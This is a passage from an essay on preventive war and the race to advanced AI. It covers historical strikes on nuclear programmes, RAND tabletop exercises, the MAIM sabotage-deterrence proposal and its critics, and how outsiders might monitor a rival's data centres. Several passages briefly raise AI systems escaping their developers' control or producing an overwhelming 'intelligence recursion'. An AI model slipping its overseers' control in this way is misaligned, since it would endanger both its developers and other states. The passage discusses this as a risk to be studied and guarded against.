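Preventive wars are harder to count. Jack Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that prevention is a motive and not a type of war. A government that fears a rival's growth may also want the rival's territory or want to distract voters at home, so the useful question is how much the fear contributed. Levy held that the motive grows stronger when a state expects a steeper decline and thinks a later war is more likely, but that it does not make war inevitable.

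The First World War shows why these wars are hard to count. Reiter classed it as preemptive, but German leaders also feared that Russia would finish greatly expanding its army and railways by about 1917. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that this longer-term fear was the main cause, and that powerful states expecting a deep decline have started most major wars. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work when they observe that states have started preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. If Reiter and Copeland are both right, fear of an imminent attack has very rarely caused wars, and fear of decline has caused more of them, including some of the worst.

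Nuclear programmes offer a closer comparison with AI, because a state can bomb a programme without fighting a full war. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled data on pairs of states from 1941 to 2000 and recorded when one attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the other's nuclear facilities. Including attacks that governments considered but rejected avoids much of the problem with counting only wars. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the other state had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign-policy interests differed sharply.

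Governments have reacted to who was building the bomb as well as to the bomb itself. A rival's disposition, or at least its past conduct, therefore helps explain these decisions. But the data only show what governments did, which may not have been wise, and a factor that makes leaders consider an attack need not make them carry it out. All three risk factors were present between the United States and China in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack.

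### China, 1964: the strike that did not happen

In the early 1960s, China looked very hostile to American officials. It had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier, and Mao Zedong had spoken of nuclear war as something China could survive. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

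Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued for restraint. He thought China would have only a small, vulnerable force for years and would be cautious with it, since using it would invite destruction. He also thought bombing would at best delay China's program, and that American intelligence might not have found all the facilities. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but agreed to seriously consider striking the nuclear sites if the two countries started fighting for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

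The advisers had in effect chosen actual hostilities with China as the trigger. They did not treat China's known ambition or the approaching test as enough. The test then revealed a gap in their information, because American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and China's used enriched uranium. If the president had bombed the suspected plutonium reactor that summer, the test could have gone ahead anyway, and the United States would have been at war with China.

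Five years later, during border fighting with China, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack either. China never used the bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, which few supporters of a strike would have predicted.

### Iraq, 1981: did the bombing speed up the bomb?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed that Saddam Hussein would use a nuclear weapon against Israel. Begin attacked when he did because he feared losing the chance, rather than because of evidence that Iraq was about to attack. Iraq was expected to load the reactor with fuel soon, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election that month and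 did not trust his opponents to act.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam to start a secret and much more determined nuclear weapons programme. She found that the earlier programme had been drifting, without a firm political decision to build a weapon. Her findings challenged the view, held by many people for years, that the raid proved preventive strikes work. In a 2005 article, Reiter reported that Iraq's programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to about 7,000 after the attack. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, and the war and the inspections that followed stopped the effort.

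Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. The secret programme had to use slow and difficult methods of enriching uranium, and Osirak might have given Saddam a quicker route. Hal Brands and David Palkki also found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had hoped a nuclear weapon would allow Iraq to fight a conventional war against Israel. Begin's judgement of Saddam was therefore better than his critics supposed, even if the raid made the immediate problem worse.

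After Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, by contrast, Syria is not known to have tried again. The two raids suggest that the effect of a strike depends heavily on what the target can do next. Iraq had money, trained staff and ten years to try again. China's AI companies would have all of these after a strike on one data centre, and probably copies of the model.

### Iran: from a worm to a war

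The United States and Israel are widely believed to have first tried a milder measure, a computer worm called Stuxnet that researchers discovered in 2010. It made the uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges it had installed. President Bush had approved the operation around the time Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, so the trigger was a growing capability. According to the journalist David Sanger, the operation was partly meant to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant.

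American officials told Sanger that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran replaced the broken machines and went on accumulating enriched uranium. Nobody outside the two governments can settle which estimate is right. The operation did avoid a war that neither side wanted at the time.

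A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment and opened its facilities to inspection. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had begun steps towards a weapon, though American intelligence had judged in March that it was not building one. Iran's air defences and its allies in Lebanon were unusually weak after a year of fighting, which made an attack less risky. The United States joined the attack on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites, and Trump said they had been obliterated.

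Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, in the middle of negotiations, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials called the war preemptive. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Iran would have responded to an Israeli attack by hitting American bases. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said there was no evidence that Iran meant to strike first.

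The talks had run into something much like Fearon's commitment problem. Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* that Iran had already pledged in February never to have a nuclear weapon. But it would not give up enrichment, and its promise did little to reassure governments worried about what it could do if it changed its mind. Iran also had reason to doubt the United States, which had left an earlier agreement while Iran was complying with it.

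The war is still going on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, a ceasefire and a memorandum signed in June halted large-scale fighting, but both sides have since traded strikes, and the nuclear dispute remains unresolved. Outsiders also don't know how much of the nuclear programme is left. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) described a confidential IAEA report from about the start of June, in which the agency admitted it had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who said the strikes had badly damaged key sites but warned that Iran might still have enough 60% enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

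By November the IAEA also did not know exactly where an underground enrichment site at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that the stock in question was 441 kilograms. That is almost exactly what the agency had estimated just before the first Israeli attack, when its inspectors were still working in Iran.

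It is too early to say whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely. They destroyed equipment that will take time to replace, and Iran is not known to have built a weapon. But they also left the attackers knowing much less about what Iran was doing, and gave its new leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent. A government planning to bomb a data centre should expect both effects. It should also expect to know less about its rival afterwards than Israel does about Iran, because a model file is easier to hide than 441 kilograms of uranium.

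### Would anyone go to war over AGI?

In all these cases, the countries attacked had no nuclear weapons, and China was not attacked before or after it acquired them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, so the record gives some reason to expect restraint. But some people think AGI would give its owner lasting dominance over everyone else, which no bomb programme offered. Leaders who believed this might take risks that Lyndon Johnson would not.

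Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, set out four variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely:

- how large, fast and lasting a shift in power the state expects;
- how well force would work;
- what force would cost;
- how far the state's leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger.

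The first and third variables matter in the two-period example, where A attacks only if it expects a steep decline and would not lose too much in a war. The second, whether an attack would succeed, was Robert Johnson's worry about China, since bombing might not work. The fourth is B's disposition. If A thinks that a stronger B would leave it alone, even a large shift in power is no reason to fight. Begin attacked Iraq's reactor partly because he was sure that Saddam would not leave Israel alone. But a rival's known readiness to compete would not be enough to produce an attack unless the other three variables also favored one.

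Burdette and Demelash then worked through three scenarios in which the pressure for prevention might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same result but replaces the working paper's term "preventive war" with "preventive attack". The change makes sense because a state could sabotage or bomb a project without starting a war, as Israel did in Syria.

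The finding about monopolies differs from most discussion of AI sabotage, in which the attacker is a desperate laggard. The variables suggest why the leader could be more dangerous. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival over a system that didn't exist yet and might never work. A state that already had AGI would know what the system could do, and might expect its new weapons to make an attack more effective and retaliation less likely. If the United States got AGI first, China could therefore be in the most danger afterwards, while it was trying to catch up. Chinese leaders who follow this reasoning have more reason to fear American success than an American attack today, and that fear could push them to act early.

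Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either country would attack first. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it would be hard to justify risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Destroying a rival's whole AI programme also might not be feasible. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive war would be especially likely if one side could see the other's AI improving itself explosively. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, into a war.

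The estimate that an attack is unlikely therefore depends on what leaders believe, which could change quickly. According to a passage quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk an attack. Many more people expect rapid change now than when Burdette and Demelash wrote.

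Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. The dilemma is real, but advisers would not solve it by staying silent, because leaders would still hear about AGI from companies that want their money. Leaders are likely to be safer with an adviser who also explains how uncertain a lasting first-mover advantage is and how badly a strike could go.

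To make attacks less effective, Burdette and Demelash recommend that if AGI depends on a few huge data centres, the work should be moved to dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so that no single strike could stop it. The two-period example's assumption that one war settles the matter would then no longer hold.

### What officials do in an exercise

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI project, but RAND's Day After AGI exercises put participants in a similar position. They act out a meeting of what RAND describes as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend a course of action to the president, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

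*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and it asks for government support. The first turn is close to the case of Country A, because the participants know that the rival means to compete and is funding the effort, but they have no evidence that it is preparing an attack.

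The participants disagreed about what to do, depending on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

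All the participants had heard the same report about China, so China's disposition can't explain why some wanted to go further than others. They seem to have recognised what they lacked. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first, and they saw that they would have to judge technical claims, including whether China could meet its 12-month deadline.

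Six runs of one scenario are weak evidence, and the organisers did not assign beliefs to the participants. Participants who already wanted to confront China may have found it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage, so the belief may not have caused the aggressive response. The players also knew that no real missiles would be fired. A real president would also have to weigh the possible deaths of millions of people, and real advisers might be more cautious or more frightened than those in the exercise.

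Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Role-play is well suited to preparedness because it can reveal which decisions officials have no plan for and which facts they will demand in the first hour. RAND has continued with other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with an AI-generated virus. More sessions alone will not establish how often leaders would attack.

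A better design could at least show whether beliefs about AGI change what people choose. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran the same nuclear crisis with hundreds of players and randomly varied whether a group could hack its enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own were vulnerable. RAND could similarly give half the groups in Two Moonshots an intelligence estimate that a lead in AGI would last and the other half an estimate that China could catch up within a year.

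## Would threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

RAND's players had to decide what to do once the crisis had begun, but a threat made beforehand might prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a threat in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the certainty of retaliation that deters nuclear powers from attacking one another. Under MAIM, a state that made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, so it would have little reason to try.

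### How the threat would work

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that if only one state had a superintelligence, its superhuman AI scientists might invent new weapons faster than any rival could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on the state's promise to use this power peacefully. They would also fear that the state might lose control of the system, which could hurt its allies as badly as its enemies.

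Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think interference is feasible. The leading projects need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most AI labs have weak security, and the best chips depend on fragile supply chains. A leader who understood this would slow down and negotiate.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises how interference could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

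Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang added measures to make the arrangement more stable. States would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would check where advanced chips were, inspect one another's data centres, and avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. Burdette and Demelash advise nearly the opposite, which is to disperse and harden AI projects so that an attack becomes pointless. A country can't fully follow both, because hardening its project may panic rivals who can't stop it, while leaving it exposed may tempt them to attack.

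The paper also held that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation. Abecassis asked why, if so, states were not visibly threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Sabotage might be covert, and states may see no need for it until a rival gets much closer to superintelligence, so the lack of visible attacks in 2025 was only weak evidence against the claim. Still, the claim was based on what states could do rather than on anything they were known to have done.

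### What would set off the sabotage?

The phrase "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" mixes an act, the bid, with a motive, because "aggressive" and "for dominance" describe the state's reasons. If Country A used the phrase as its trigger, it would first have to determine Country B's disposition, which specialists on China could not agree on.

Hendrycks soon gave a more usable example of a red line in a post that Abecassis quotes, which was using thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research that people do with AI's help. They think it is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and a likely way for a developer to lose control.

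Under this definition, MAIM's trigger is an act by B that goes beyond a disposition to compete but is much less than an attack. In Walzer's terms, the act is at most a preparation. Neither an ordinary training run nor B's announcement that it means to lead the world in AI would set off the sabotage. A doesn't need to know B's motives, since a system that escaped B's control could harm A even if B's leaders were entirely peaceful.

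The rival's disposition still matters to Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because they assume the worst about it. They say no state could trust a rival that was the only one with superintelligence. This is close to Kant's view that a neighbour's formidable power can wrong a weaker state before the neighbour has done anything.

They also call the sabotage "preemption" and argue that a state could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself used the term "preventive sabotage", which is more accurate because a recursion may produce the means of attack even if no one is planning an attack. Their September 2025 comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme has become less encouraging since the war that began in February 2026.

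### Would a state carry out the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made some of the earliest objections in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, because a state that fears superintelligence and can't see what its rival is doing will be tempted to strike early whether or not anyone has heard of MAIM. They argue that agreed steps and inspections would reduce the temptation. They add that the coercive party is the one seeking total dominance, so the objection confuses self-defence with aggression.

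The reply about the race is partly right. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make it easier for leaders to order an attack based on bad information. The reply about self-defence settles less than they suggest, because a threat can be both defensive and coercive, and B will call its own project defensive too.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, raises the concern that a threat of sabotage would not be believable. The article assumes that the United States leads and that China would threaten sabotage. A 2018 American policy review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew that, they would treat China's threat as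 a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American nuclear threat as evidence that vague warnings work, since nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But this example weakens their own proposal, because if a vague nuclear threat protects American power stations, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. They could answer that China would begin with steps too small to provoke a nuclear response. It probably would, but such small steps may not do much to stop a project.

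Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. That taboo has weakened since March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in what The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. But those attacks came during a war, when the United States, Amazon's home country, was already bombing Iran.

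The RAND researchers' most awkward objection is that a threat of sabotage might fail even if the rival believed it. A state that races and is sabotaged loses much the same thing as a state that gives up its project, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple calculation shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 units to B and costs 10 to run, and A's sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. If losing the project is the only penalty, racing is worth 10 on average (20% of 100, minus 10) and giving up is worth nothing, so B races. To deter B, sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time, or more than 99% if the project were worth 1,000 units. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance therefore have especially strong reason to doubt that merely threatening to stop a project would deter anyone.

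A could add a penalty by threatening B's other assets. In the example with an 80% success rate, an expected penalty of more than 10 units would deter B. This would shift deterrence from denial, which makes an unwanted action likely to fail, to punishment, which makes the other side regret the action even if it succeeds. Abecassis, who draws this distinction, thinks MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and that punishment brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

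Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew they were the most likely to provoke sabotage. The calculation also leaves out B's fear of A. If B is racing mainly because it thinks A will, being able to sabotage A's project makes it safer for B to hold back. This may be the best argument for MAIM, but it works only if each side is confident that it could stop the other.

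### Where is the red line?

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: the rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. That state must also appear both able and willing to carry out the threat. The penalty must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to potential gains and losses.

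He thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest weakness. A state that waits until a rival has put automated researchers to work is leaving its response until almost the last possible moment, and some people expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to respond. The rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. This worry is already more than theoretical. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up research there, but no one could say exactly when that work stopped being ordinary.

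Drawing the line earlier, at models that could run a recursion, has other problems. A model that is very good at programming is likely to be useful for AI research too, whatever its makers intended. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training. A line that covered every dangerous model would therefore also cover a lot of harmless commercial work.

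Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, since laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney argues similarly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

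In these examples, a country can easily stay well clear of a vague line. Russia loses very little by keeping its aircraft at home, and it is easy to avoid attacking a power grid. But every improvement in AI brings the country developing it closer to a recursion, so it can stay well clear of a vague line only by giving up work that its rivals also regard as legitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a line can be too vague, and they think a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be useless. They expect talks to clarify the line, and if the talks fail, the first acts of sabotage would show that the rival had crossed it. But if A reveals the line only by attacking, the line isn't a trigger in the strict sense.

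Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat depends on spotting violations, which a state may be unable to do without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with spying and add inspections later. This could solve the problem if spies can learn enough, which is uncertain. If they can't, the early threats would be based on the kind of poor intelligence that worried the researchers at RAND.

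His own remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and buildings more easily than software, and they would have more time to respond. But capability alone would become the trigger, whatever the owner intended, and everyone would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed something similar in *Time* in 2023. He wanted countries to agree to halt frontier AI development and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. Members would at least know the rule in advance. But a country outside the agreement could object that it had never accepted the limit, so Walzer's point about arms races that break an agreed limit would do little to support the attackers' case.

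### How long would sabotage delay a project?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work for long. The owners of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move the training run elsewhere, and in time they may learn to spread the work over many sites or move it to places that are hard to attack. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises he had joined or observed, American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and this slowed progress on both sides. By April 2025 he had not come across an exercise in which any kind of attack halted development, though he called this a limited sample.

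Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leading projects are vulnerable now and that protecting them would take a lot of time and money, which their owners would rather spend on competing. They want to prevent the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can check one another's conduct more reliably, and don't claim that sabotage could hold back superintelligence for ever.

The value of a delay depends on which side is delayed. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If China delayed American developers by six months while continuing its own work, it could catch up. If the United States then did the same to China, it would regain its lead, and both countries would have slowed down without an agreement. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM counted stealing a rival's model as a form of sabotage because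 it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would destroy nothing, and a frightened country that was behind might well prefer it, but it would also put the most dangerous system in more hands.

The delay would also give the victim a reason to protect itself better. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project after refusing transparency and ignoring earlier steps, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But hardening is weak evidence of belligerence, because B would harden its data centres after an act of sabotage whether it was aggressive or frightened, and after Iran's drone attacks even a company with no interest in geopolitics might do so. Refusing transparency is better evidence, provided A would have accepted the same demand itself.

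### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. The three already at issue are an unmistakable red line, clear warning that the other side has crossed it, and a response almost certain to work. The other four are that the victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it, that the victim can still retaliate, that the weapons stay under their owners' control, and that both sides understand all this.

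Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these features don't matter, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A saboteur tries to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need forces that could survive an attack by a superintelligence. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of sabotage by anyone makes the project less attractive. They are right about this, and also right that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions have often looked doubtful.

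But the features that remain matter more when the threat is sabotage instead of retaliation. A nuclear power can let its rival own thousands of warheads and respond only if the rival uses them. Under MAIM, a state has to act while the rival is still building its AI, on weaker evidence and with less time to correct a mistake. A state that waits too long may not get another chance, which pushes it to act early, but acting on a false alarm would mean attacking a country that had done nothing unusual.

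### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney later distinguished the prediction that states will behave as MAIM expects from the recommendation that they should. The prediction depends on three claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. In this case, too, the United States is in the lead and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. | 70% | Automated research could produce a decisive lead, and slowly enough for China to notice. | Nuclear weapons are very hard to neutralise, and influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's models lead to superintelligence. |
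| China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. | 60% | No American promise could bind the United States once it was dominant. | China will fear escalation and may expect to catch up anyway. |
| The United States will back down. | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. | Leaders may think that China is bluffing, or may not want to look weak. |

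Multiplying the estimates gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. That seems too low on Delaney's own figures, because the second claim already includes a delay of six months. The chance of the delay is therefore 70% of 60%, or 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. The second claim also counts only delays caused by attacks, so the calculation would miss a threat that worked so well it never had to be carried out. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably fail.

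Delaney thinks that whether states *should* try to make MAIM work depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to dominate it. People who disagree about these will want opposite policies. Someone who favours MAIM might build data centres far from cities and military bases and avoid the strongest security, so that rivals can see what is going on and could use a cyberattack instead of missiles. Someone who favours an American race would harden everything and promise severe retaliation. Both have reason to fund research on verification.

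Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing to AGI, think that international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the promised benefits of racing with much less risk. They are comparing deterrence with an unrestrained race, which is easy to improve on. The comparison gives little support to threats when the two sides could get the same restraint by agreement. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats.

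### Did an American think tank call for strikes on China?

The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, written by Jacob Stokes and published on 27 August 2026, makes nine main recommendations. None of them is to bomb Chinese data centres, although news sites reported in early September that Stokes wanted the United States to consider doing so. The closest is to hold an exercise on when to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, like those RAND has already run. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with both China and allies, and to find better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced models.

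In passages of the report that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, published on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes calls strikes on data centres the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

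Stokes made his remark that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify such measures at an online event on 3 September. News coverage of the remark goes back to the *South China Morning Post*, so it rests on one newspaper's account, while anyone can read the recommendations in the original report. Retellings soon merged the remark with the recommendations. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, described the report simply as suggesting strikes. It is fair to say that Stokes wants the government to study strikes, but that does not amount to proposing that it carry them out.

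The reaction was still hostile. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but argued that open discussion of strikes still poisons the atmosphere.

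That complaint has some merit, because a planner in Beijing can't easily tell an exercise meant to find reasons for restraint from a rehearsal. But American officials who have never discussed what evidence they would need are more likely to act on bad evidence in a crisis. The exercise would be most useful if it forced officials to replace "AGI" with something they could recognise. CNAS divides the future into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both do. It warns that these phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. An order to strike when China reached the cusp would be of little use to officers who couldn't tell when that had happened.

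## Could anyone tell in time that a rival's training run had become dangerous?

Country A's officers may watch Country B build a data centre for a year before any training starts there. They need to know whether the training run is dangerous, meaning that it will, unless someone interferes, produce a system that could overpower A or escape B's control. But most of the evidence available to outsiders is about the building rather than the training run.

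### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to the group's public database of them, explains that analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power use from its cooling, and their estimate of the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But an estimate can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. When they mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

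Images can also show whether a site is running. In images of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. They also saw coloured "ghosts" around some fans, a sign that the fans were turning. They judged that three of the four buildings with dense cooling were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site's computing power will rise by about three quarters by early 2028, so A can have more than a year's notice of new capacity.

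Estimates for a whole country are much less certain. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. China could also hide some of its chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggests aluminium smelters or industrial parks near large dams, where the chips' power use would look normal. It warns that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late. This scenario is a guess about what a Chinese planner might do, and cooling towers would be harder to disguise than power use. But some of Amazon's ordinary data centres hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

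Chip sales set a rough limit on what a country can run. Cottier and Bye checked their estimate for the Huawei site this way and found it would account for about 11% of the company's best chips, which is plausible. But sales figures don't show what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would make sellers check who their customers are. The same problem arises with American AI companies, which rent much of their computing power and often keep secret which sites they use.

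Anyone can test a published model, and many Chinese companies let people download theirs. But these tests show only the least that a company can do, because it may have a stronger model that it hasn't published. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results produced with an internal model, and outsiders learned about that ability when the company chose to tell them.

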